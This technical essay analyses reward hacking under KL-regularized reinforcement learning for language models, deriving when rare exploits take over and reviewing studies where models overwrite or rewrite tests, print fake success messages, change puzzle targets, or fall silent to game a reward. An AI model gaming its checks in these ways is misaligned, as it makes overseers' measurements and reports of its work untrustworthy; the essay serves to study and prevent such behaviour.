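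Dymetman argues that a target pass rate is easier to interpret than β, and gives the formula for converting one into the other. A target of 90% corresponds to β = 0.28 on the easy prompt and 0.11 on the hard one. At those settings the policy tampers in 0.4% of attempts on the easy prompt and 82% on the hard one, so we cannot tell from the pass rate alone how often the policy tampers.

### Why hard tasks favour exploits

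As β shrinks, the probability of a failed attempt goes to zero, leaving only the exploit and honest success. If the reference model produces the same exploit with probability p = 0.001 on every prompt, the exploit eventually accounts for most passes on any task the model solves honestly less than once in 1,000 attempts. Making a task harder lowers s, the reference model's rate of honest success, so the exploit's limiting share rises even if p stays the same.

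In practice p may rise too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable exploits in text games, including a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code. They ran five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each combination. For most models and games, the share of runs in which the model used an exploit rose steadily with difficulty.

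*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared standard tasks with harder variants that had the same exploits. Successful honest completions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. None of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. The pattern across all 13 models is significant, although increases that small are not significant for a single model.

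Both studies tested finished models without training them further. Their results are relevant to the formula's inputs, p and s, and suggest that a base rate measured on easy prompts will understate p on hard ones.

The difficulty of the exploit also matters. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a hint that served as a loophole, and varied how hard the hint was to use. Reward approached its maximum of 1 in every condition, within a few training steps for a direct hint and progressively more slowly for more complex ones. A lower p would explain the delay, and an even lower s would explain why the exploit still took over. The reward curves cannot confirm that it did, because a correct solution and an exploit both earn a reward of 1.

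### Why the pooled share can rise

Developers often report one hacking rate for a whole training set. That rate can rise even if the mix of exploits and honest successes stays the same on every prompt.

In this example, two prompts are equally common. On the first, the reference model passes half the time, and 2% of its passes are exploits. On the second, it passes 1% of the time, and 90% of its passes are exploits. The pooled exploit share is the number of exploit passes on both prompts divided by the total number of passes.

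| Policy | Pass rate, first prompt | Pass rate, second prompt | Pooled exploit share of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 50% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 99% | 60% | 35% |
| Limit as β → 0 | 100% | 100% | 46% |

The exploit shares on the two prompts are 2% and 90% in every row. When the penalty is strong, nearly all the passes come from the first prompt, so the pooled share is near 2%. As the penalty weakens, the second prompt contributes more passes, and the pooled share approaches the average of the two, 46%.

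Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the general formula. Between the reference model and the limit, the pooled share changes by

−Cov(pass rate, exploit share) / (mean pass rate),

where the covariance and the mean run over prompts under the reference model. The pooled share rises if exploits make up more of the passes on prompts with low pass rates, and falls if the reverse holds. In their test environment of 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepts some wrong answers, this effect alone raises the pooled share by 0.057.

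A rising pooled rate is therefore weak evidence that training favours exploits over honest successes. Testing this requires measuring the exploit's share of passes on each prompt before and after training.

### A run in which the mix stayed the same

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks using GRPO with no KL penalty. The test suites used in training average about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. These programs are exploits in the sense used here, though their code reads like an honest attempt. Zhang detected them with a second suite of about 100 tests per task.

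The exploits' share was already at its long-run level in the first training steps. Over 400 steps it stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third, and it did not grow in a run extended to 800 steps. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model predicted where the exploits would earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks.

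This is roughly what the tilt predicts, and the result is more informative because β was zero, so the objective did not require the mix to stay the same. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. The second suite is also imperfect, because an audit of all 2,821 rewarded exploits in the first model family confirmed that about 48% were wrong code.

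### When honest reward is scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied an exploit that is much easier to recognize. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 4 and 3 billion parameters) on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt told them to. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3, whether the solution was correct or the model had overwritten the test function. Training used GRPO with β = 0.001 and 256 responses per step.

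Hacking came in three phases, which Wu and Tang observed with five random seeds for each model:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The models wrote new tests that their own solutions could not pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
- After about step 25, rewriting returned in a form that worked. The models replaced the tests with statements that printed a success message, and this soon dominated training.

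By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of the test problems and Llama on 78.9%. When trained without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the problems honestly and Llama solved 6.8%.

Wu and Tang suspected that the return of hacking depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did go back. They then limited the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner under lower caps.

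The switch to easier problems fits p/(p + s) well, since it raises s. The cap leaves the starting model's p and s unchanged but discards some of the reinforcement for honest solutions, so exploits and honest successes no longer count equally. It shows that scarce honest reward speeds up hacking, an effect on training dynamics that the closed form does not describe.

The early failures also show why p must exclude exploits that do not pass. Attempts to rewrite the tests were common from the first step, but the version that worked was a different behaviour and may have had a far lower base rate.

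Phi-4-mini's final hacking rate is harder to reconcile with the formula. Passing responses earn the highest reward, so the tilt never makes them less probable than under the reference model. An optimal policy that hacks 99.9% of the time leaves at most 0.1% for honest successes, so the starting model could have honestly solved at most one problem in 1,000. That seems too low for a model that reached 15.2% when it trained without access to the tests. It is more likely that training pushed honest solutions below their starting rate, which the tilt cannot do.

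### Why training can change the mix

Ordinary gradient ascent does not preserve the odds between equally rewarded responses. Consider a policy with a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each response to one prompt, where V is the pass rate. The gradient of expected reward with respect to a response's logit is its probability times its reward minus V. For two passing responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the log-odds therefore change at a rate proportional to

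(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

When two responses earn the same reward, the gradient update makes the more common one increasingly likely relative to the rarer one until every response passes. Li and colleagues point out that an update that multiplies each probability by a function of its reward would keep the odds between them fixed. The gradient depends on the probabilities of individual responses, not on class totals. An exploit that takes the same form every time can therefore become more likely relative to honest solutions that are spread over many variants, even if the totals p and s start out equal.

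Because real networks share weights across prompts, an update on one task can also make an exploit more or less likely on another. Dymetman argues that if a network cannot represent the optimal policy, a weak penalty may push it to concentrate on a few passing responses that it can produce reliably. In a toy model with 27 possible sequences, nine of them passing, the policy put 97% of its probability on one sequence at β = 0.1.

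The closed form also has no variable for training steps, so it cannot predict when hacking will take hold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with exploitable rewards, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and measured the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. A higher initial hacking rate did not always make this happen sooner, which is compatible with p/(p + s) because that expression also depends on the honest success rate. But even with the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

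## How improbable an exploit is under the reference model

The base rate p is the sum of ρ(y) over every response y that carries out the exploit, whatever its wording, so p can be large even when each term is tiny.

### From token probabilities to a base rate

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the tokens of a 400-token response have an average negative log-probability of 0.5 nats, the total is 200 nats, and the response has a probability of about 10^−87.

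Almost every long response, honest or not, is about that improbable. If a coding model tampers with its tests in 1% of attempts, that 1% is divided among a vast number of scripts that differ in variable names, comments and line order.

The log-improbability L, the log-odds against the exploit, therefore depends mostly on the choices that separate the exploit from honest work. Suppose that when the model chooses a file to edit, it picks the test file with probability 0.001, and then tampers successfully 80% of the time. Then p = 0.0008 and L = 7.1. Picking the test file accounts for 6.9 of those nats. The hundreds of tokens that follow add only 0.2, because most ways of writing them still tamper with the tests. If the exploit also required guessing an eight-digit code, only one guess in 10^8 would work, and L would rise by 18.4 to about 25.6.

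Repeated opportunities have the opposite effect. An agent that takes 50 steps, with a 0.001 chance of starting to tamper at each one, will tamper in 4.9% of episodes, so L is 3.0.

The probability of one particular string is easy to compute but can be far below p. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), most of the experiments on misuse measure the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Jones and colleagues point out that this misses other sentences with the same content. For an exploit, the probability of one string therefore gives a lower bound on p and an upper bound on L.

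### The base rate depends on the prompt

Exploit rates tend to be higher on harder tasks, as the experiments with planted exploits showed, but the wording of a prompt also matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. Paraphrasing could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10^−12 for the original wording and 0.0015 for the worst paraphrase.

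If those were base rates of an exploit with a reward advantage of 1, L would fall from 26.0 to 6.5 and the critical β would rise from 0.038 to 0.154. The true gap may be smaller, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, and brute-force sampling cannot check a probability as low as 10^−12. But when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, it did take fewer samples to get a harmful answer.

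For an agent, the context also includes the system prompt, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. An error message showing that the test file is writable could raise the probability of tampering for the rest of the episode. The base rate for the original prompt is an average over all the contexts the reference model might create through its own actions.

### Counting exploits in samples

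The simplest way to estimate p is to sample N responses from the reference model and count the exploits. If there are none, the 95% upper confidence bound on p solves (1−p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N because ln 20 ≈ 3.

Ten thousand clean samples therefore show that p is below 0.0003 and L is above 8.1. With Δ = 1, the critical β is then below 0.123, so a penalty weight of 0.123 or more prevents takeover in the two-class case. Showing the same for β = 0.04 would require more than 200 billion clean samples, because p would have to be below 1.4 × 10^−11.

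Evaluations that sample only a few responses per query can miss many harmful ones. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful queries to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the most likely token at each step, 1.6% of the queries got a harmful response. With 10,000 samples per query, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

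Once the samples include a few exploits, they estimate p well enough for most purposes. Ten exploits in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval for p of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. At Δ = 1, this puts the critical β between 0.13 and 0.16.

### Sampling from a model that cheats more often

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of rarer exploits. It draws responses from a second model q, called the proposal, that exploits more often. Each exploit counts as ρ(y)/q(y), and every other response counts as zero. The average is an unbiased estimate of p as long as q can produce every exploit that the reference model can.

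Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10^−4. The method needs access to the model's weights and an automatic judge that recognizes the behaviour. It also works poorly if the proposal produces different exploits from the reference model. A finite sample may then contain none of the exploits that make up most of p, in which case the estimate will be too low and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

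An exponential tilt is a natural proposal, since it favours high-scoring responses while staying close to the reference model. Dorman and colleagues sample from a series of tilts and combine the results, and they note that the objectives used to align language models have the same form. In the two-class case, the log-odds rule gives L directly if the policy is actually at the optimum. Suppose an optimal policy at β = 0.1 tampers in 1% of attempts, with Δ = 1. Its log-odds are −4.6, so L = 10 + 4.6 = 14.6, a base rate of about one in two million. Ten thousand samples from that policy would contain about 100 exploits, while ten thousand from the reference model would probably contain none.

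In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling and a rival approach on estimating how often a random input makes a small transformer rank a given token first. The randomness was in the input, not the response. They tested models with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and 256 target tokens for each combination, with true probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each method to 65,536 calls to the model.

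The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates the probability from its tail, so it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the behaviour. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns n samples into n² synthetic ones. Importance sampling had lower error than activation extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling.

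That ranking depends on how one scores the errors. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's outputs using the known answers, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark without the adjustment. Importance sampling frequently gave zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds, was less biased, but its estimates scattered more from token to token.

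When setting a penalty, underestimating the exploit's probability is worse than overestimating it, because it makes L look too large and the critical β too small, so a weak penalty seems sufficient.

### Extrapolating to more prompts

A training set may contain far more prompts than anyone can test thoroughly. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a behaviour on each of 100 to 1,000 queries and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. They transform each probability into −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend it to the size of the larger set.

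For rare behaviour, −ln p almost equals L, so the straight line means that the lowest L among n prompts falls as a power of n, and the highest critical β rises as a power of n. For example, if the lowest L were 12 among 100 prompts and 9 among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 would be 6.75. At Δ = 1, the highest critical β would rise from 0.083 to 0.111 to 0.148.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with forecasts for up to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and too low 72% of the time.

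Most of those tests used the probability of one fixed sentence. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term, and the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. All of the forecasts assume that the larger set of queries comes from the same distribution as the small one. A curriculum that moves on to harder tasks would break that assumption.

### What an error in p does to the threshold

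If an estimate of a small p is wrong by a factor of k, L is wrong by about ln k. A factor of 10 shifts L by about 2.3 nats, and a factor of 50 by about 3.9. The effect on the critical β depends on how large L is.

| Estimated p | Critical β at Δ = 1 | If the true p is 10 times higher | If the true p is 50 times higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^−2 | 0.218 | 0.455 | the exploit is already as common as honest behaviour |
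| 10^−4 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| 10^−6 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 10^−12 | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.042 |

Misestimating an exploit's probability by a given factor changes the critical β less when the exploit is rarer. This helps because rare exploits are the hardest to measure. An estimate of 10^−6 that is 50 times too low still gives a critical β within about 30% of the true one. The exploit's share of the optimal policy at a fixed β is more sensitive to the error, since its odds change by the full factor of 50.

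### Why simple exploits stay probable in new situations

Sampling measures p only in situations that someone can set up in advance. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument about situations nobody has seen. It treats the reference model as an imitator trained to predict what trusted people would do. Developers want to keep the policy close to those people, but the KL penalty keeps it close to the imitator.

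Divergence from the imitator differs from divergence from the people it imitates because KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator, lacking proof of this, gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

The imitator in their main theorem is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data. It gives each program a prior weight of 2^−length, with length in bits, so it favours simple explanations. Now let some event E happen for the first time. Theorem 1 states that for any target below the best achievable value, there is a policy that beats the target and whose divergence from the imitator has a bound that depends only on a description length. (Value here means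 expected value under the imitator's own predictions of the world.)

Call that length ℓ. It is the number of bits needed to compute the reward function, to recognize E, and to compute one number that the search for a good policy requires, plus a constant for the search code itself. The proof has three steps:

- Take any program in the imitator's mixture and make a modified copy. The copy behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it. This adds at most ℓ bits, so the copy has at least 2^−ℓ times the prior weight of the original.
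- E has never happened before, so each copy has made exactly the same predictions as its original. No amount of past data can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
- Once E happens, the copies together hold at least 2^−ℓ of the total weight, and they all predict the high-reward policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

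The log-ratio of policy to imitator is then at most ℓ ln 2 for every sequence, so its average under the policy, the KL divergence, is also at most ℓ ln 2. (The published theorem divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, so its stated bound is looser.) If the high-reward policy always exploits, the imitator exploits with probability at least 2^−ℓ. For ℓ = 30, this lower bound is about one in a billion, which corresponds to 20.8 nats.

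The bound does not depend on the number of steps after E, because switching to the new behaviour adds to the KL penalty once and continuing it adds nothing more. If rewards add up over an episode, a longer episode increases Δ without changing the bound on L, so the critical β can grow with episode length.

More training data barely helps, although it can make E more complex because the simplest events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a time step with a short description, such as step 10^12, counts as a simple new event.

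It is debatable how much of this carries over to real models. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is an unrealistic algorithm. They defend it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, which better predictors might come to resemble. Another problem is that a short program can take an enormous amount of computation to run. The copies in the proof search through possible policies without any time limit, which a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about complicated plans, and better evidence about simple behaviour that a network can already produce.

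If ℓ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. At β = 0.04, an exploit would then need a reward advantage of up to 28 to take over, and an advantage of 28 is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.001, it would need at most 0.69.

People can recognize a won game or a passing test suite however it came about, so a reward can apply to methods that no demonstrator used. I am therefore only partly convinced by another possible objection, that a model that can predict reward in a new situation can probably predict normal behaviour there as well.

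### Silence in the Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues also tested for the effect in a real model. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without fine-tuning, wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. Mixtral was also the reference model for that policy. The reward was an automatic classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were.

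The experiments first used a constant penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and with a higher penalty the policy never learned anything. The experiments then used a hard limit of either 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence over a 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The policy used much of its budget in the first few messages. After that, staying silent added little KL divergence, because Mixtral readily continues a pattern of empty messages. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for a full switch to silence, and the policy succeeded only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared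 pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation to 512 tokens under the same total KL budget, silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10. This would be expected if switching to silence uses up part of the budget only once. If the limit had applied to each token separately, spreading the same budget over twice as many tokens should have made the policy look more normal.

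If a policy is silent in every conversation and stays within 20 nats of the reference model, the reference model must be silent in at least e^−20 of conversations, or about one in 500 million. For 10 nats, the minimum is one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher repeatedly says nothing in even that share of real conversations, but they did not count such conversations. The evidence is also limited to three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, of which they discarded one because it had not learned to earn much reward. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment does not test whether high-reward policies tend to be simple. It does show that a few unusual choices can lead a language model into behaviour that it then continues with almost no further KL divergence.

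They propose changing the imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) had designed one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a human for help. If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, which holds with high probability for a suitable setting, no action gets more probability than the real demonstrator would give it. An exploit that the demonstrator would never use then has a base rate of zero, so the KL-regularized optimal policy never uses it, however large the reward.

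Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a language model, so no experiment supports it. The imitator might also have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations, though the theory guarantees the requests become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues add that tying a policy this closely to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses human performance.

### A trace of cheating in the training data

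Developers can also raise p by accident. Before reinforcement learning, they often fine-tune a model on worked examples from a stronger model, and the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few of those examples contain cheating.

The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 examples, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those, or roughly 190, were exploits.

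Keeping only the passing examples is equivalent to sampling from the stronger model conditioned on passing, so the 1.2% is that model's p/(p + s), pooled over all the puzzles. Fine-tuning then trains the smaller model to reproduce this mix.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Without the fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat. With it, several others did too, starting from a rate near zero and picking up the exploit within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

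The cheating examples caused the cheating, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of puzzles without cheating. In another test, they fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Cheating rose most slowly at 5% in all three models tested. Two of the models also ended with less cheating at 5% than at the higher shares, while cheating in Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every share.

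A rise in p explains much of this. If fine-tuning raised p from one in a million to 1.2%, the share of exploits in the data, L would fall from 13.8 to 4.4. At Δ = 1, which applies to puzzles the model cannot solve, the critical β would rise from 0.072 to 0.227. The effect is probably stronger on hard puzzles, because o4-mini tended to cheat when it could not find a solution. But Khalifa and colleagues did not estimate p from large samples before and after fine-tuning, and the resistance of Llama-3.1-8B suggests that the share of exploits in the data predicts p poorly.

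The formula cannot account for the final rates, just as it cannot for Phi-4-mini on the LeetCode problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B solved fewer puzzles honestly as they began to cheat, even though an honest solution also passes the test.

The examples may also determine which exploit becomes common. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target. The models differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the examples changing p for only one class of responses. A low measured base rate for rewriting tests does not indicate the base rate for changing the target.

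## How sharp the threshold is

In the two-class case, the exploit's log-odds under the optimal policy are Δ/β − L, a straight line when plotted against 1/β. Converting log-odds to a probability gives the exploit's share of responses, q:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(L − Δ/β)).

This is a logistic function of 1/β, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and crosses one half at the critical β.

A share of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −ln 9, or −2.2, and a share of 90% to log-odds of +2.2. To get from one to the other, 1/β has to rise by 4.39/Δ, whatever the exploit's base rate. The base rate determines where the climb happens, since the midpoint is at 1/β = L/Δ. Dividing the width by the midpoint gives a relative width of 4.39/L, so the climb is proportionally narrower for rarer exploits. With Δ = 1:

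| Base rate | β at 10% share | β at 50% share | β at 90% share | Relative width in 1/β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.417 | 0.218 | 0.147 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 32% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0393 | 0.0362 | 0.0335 | 16% |

β has to fall by about two thirds to take the one-in-100 exploit's share from 10% to 90%, but by only 15% for the one-in-a-trillion exploit.

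The rarer the exploit, the less warning a developer also gets as β falls. At twice the critical β, the log-odds are −L/2, so the exploit's share is roughly the square root of its base rate. That share is one in a thousand for the one-in-a-million exploit and one in a million for the one-in-a-trillion exploit, which a test of a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss. A developer who tries values of β a factor of ten apart could go from almost never seeing the exploit to seeing it in almost every sample, with no value tested in between.

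When β is fixed and the reward changes, the exploit's share goes from 10% to 90% as its reward advantage Δ rises by 4.39β, which is 0.18 at β = 0.04 and only 0.0044 at β = 0.001. This width doesn't depend on how rare the exploit is. The sudden changes that Li and Liu describe therefore have two separate causes. A weak penalty makes behaviour sensitive to small changes in reward, and a rare exploit makes it sensitive to small relative changes in β. The share responds more gradually to the base rate. At any fixed β and Δ, the exploit's odds under the reference model must increase 81-fold for its share to go from 10% to 90%.

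### Crossover or phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a point where some property of a system jumps, as the density of water does when it boils, or abruptly changes slope. Strictly speaking, an ordinary finite system has no such points, because its properties come from a finite sum of exponentials, which is smooth. If honest responses score 0, then Z = 1 − p + p·exp(Δ/β) is also such a sum, so for any fixed p between 0 and 1 the exploit's share changes smoothly with β. Takeover is therefore a crossover, which may be steep but passes through every share between the base rate and 1 as β varies.

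The crossover becomes a true transition as the exploit becomes infinitely rare. Let b be β divided by its critical value, Δ/L. The log-odds are then L(1/b − 1). As L goes to infinity, they go to minus infinity for any b above 1 and plus infinity for any b below 1, so the exploit's share jumps from 0 to 1 as b falls past 1. The rescaling is needed because, with Δ fixed, the critical β shrinks towards zero as L grows.

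Physicists reach this limit by making the system larger, and the nearest equivalent here is a longer task. Suppose an exploit works only if an agent takes n unlikely steps, each adding ℓ nats of improbability. Then L = nℓ, and the relative width shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This requires the exploit to be all-or-nothing. If the agent can exploit at some steps and not others, and each step is rewarded independently, each step has its own gentle curve with a relative width of 4.39/ℓ, which a longer task does not sharpen. A longer task also does not sharpen the curve for an exploit that is improbable only at the start, like the silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment, because L stays almost the same.

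In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a sharp transition in another limit, with no KL penalty and unlimited training. They model GRPO with a checker that makes random errors, and define J as the probability that it accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one, so wrong answers have an average reward advantage of −J over correct ones. The share of wrong answers falls to zero if J is positive and rises to one if J is negative.

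They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with β = 0 and randomly flipped the checker's verdicts. After 1,410 steps, accuracy had risen from about 13% to 20.8% with a perfect checker, barely changed at J = 0, and fallen to 0.16% at J = −0.1.

Rad and colleagues then add a penalty and conclude that the jump becomes a smooth shift between stable mixtures of right and wrong answers. This is correct for the tilt, where the shift is 4.39β wide in reward advantage and becomes a jump only as β approaches zero. The conclusion can fail in their own equation, where the reward's effect shrinks faster than the penalty's when either kind of answer is rare. With a base rate of one in a million and a reward coefficient 100 times the penalty's, the equation has two stable mixtures, one near the base rate and one with about 80% wrong answers.

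### Penalty and budget

Instead of charging for divergence, a developer can set a KL budget and look for the highest reward within it. What a given budget allows depends on the smallest divergence at which a policy can exploit with probability q. Dymetman gives the formula for two-valued rewards:

minimum KL = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

Among policies that exploit with probability q, the one with the lowest KL divergence keeps the proportions within each class unchanged, as the tilt does. This lowest divergence is zero at q = p and rises to ln(1/p) at q = 1, so even a policy that always exploits has a finite divergence.

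For the one-in-a-million exploit with Δ = 1, the same optimal policies correspond to these values of β and of the budget:

| Exploit's share | β | Minimum KL, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.072 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 0.062 | 12.1 |
| 99% | 0.054 | 13.6 |
| 100% | limit as β → 0 | 13.8 |

A KL budget of 1.38 nats, a tenth of what always exploiting requires, allows an exploit share of about 13%. Between shares of 10% and 90%, each additional nat adds 6 to 9 percentage points. Over that range the budget grows more than elevenfold, while β falls by only 27%. The share therefore rises gradually as the budget increases but abruptly as β decreases.

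This happens because the minimum KL is almost linear in the share. Its slope at share q is L plus the log-odds of q, and the optimal policy under a penalty is at the point where this slope equals Δ/β. Since the slope changes little along the curve, a small change in Δ/β moves that point a long way, whereas a budget fixes the point directly.

A KL budget also limits how often a policy can use the exploit, regardless of the reward. No policy within 6.2 nats of the reference model can use the one-in-a-million exploit in more than half of its responses. Under a fixed KL penalty, however, a large enough reward advantage always leads to takeover.

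However, a budget does little to discourage an exploit that is barely worth using. Suppose an exploit earns 0.001 more than honest work and there is no other way to increase reward. With a budget of 1.38 nats, the best policy uses all of it and exploits 13% of the time. With a penalty at β = 0.08, the exploit rate would stay at about one in a million. If honest work can also improve, that improvement uses part of the budget and leaves less for the exploit.

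The Mixtral experiment gives some support to this contrast. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning a constant penalty, as one would expect if the policy responded steeply to β, although the failure to learn at higher penalties may have been an optimization problem. With a budget of 10 nats instead of a constant penalty, the policy used almost all of it on a switch to silence that was only partly successful.

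Automatic schedules for β, such as the one in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, turn the penalty into an approximate budget, but a steep crossover makes that budget hard to maintain. For the one-in-a-million exploit with a standardized advantage of 1, lowering β from 0.09 to 0.06 in a single 1.5-fold step would raise the exploit's optimal share from 6% to 95%. A real policy might not move that far before the next adjustment.

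### What closeness to the reference model guarantees

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, bound hacking in terms of the divergence K, averaged over prompts. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.) Their argument assumes pass/fail rewards and has two steps:

- Exact gradient ascent never lowers the penalized objective, so a rise in the pass rate must pay for any divergence. If training starts at the reference model, K is at most the rise in the pass rate divided by β, and therefore at most (1 − initial pass rate)/β.
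- By Pinsker's inequality, a general result relating KL divergence to differences in probability, the exploit's probability differs from its base rate by at most √(K/2).

These bounds hold throughout training and allow for weights shared across prompts, but the second one is loose. Once K reaches 2 nats, it permits any change. With an initial pass rate of 20%, β must be above 0.4 to guarantee that K stays below 2. At 1.38 nats, the second bound permits a change of 83 percentage points, but the true maximum for the one-in-a-million exploit is 13.

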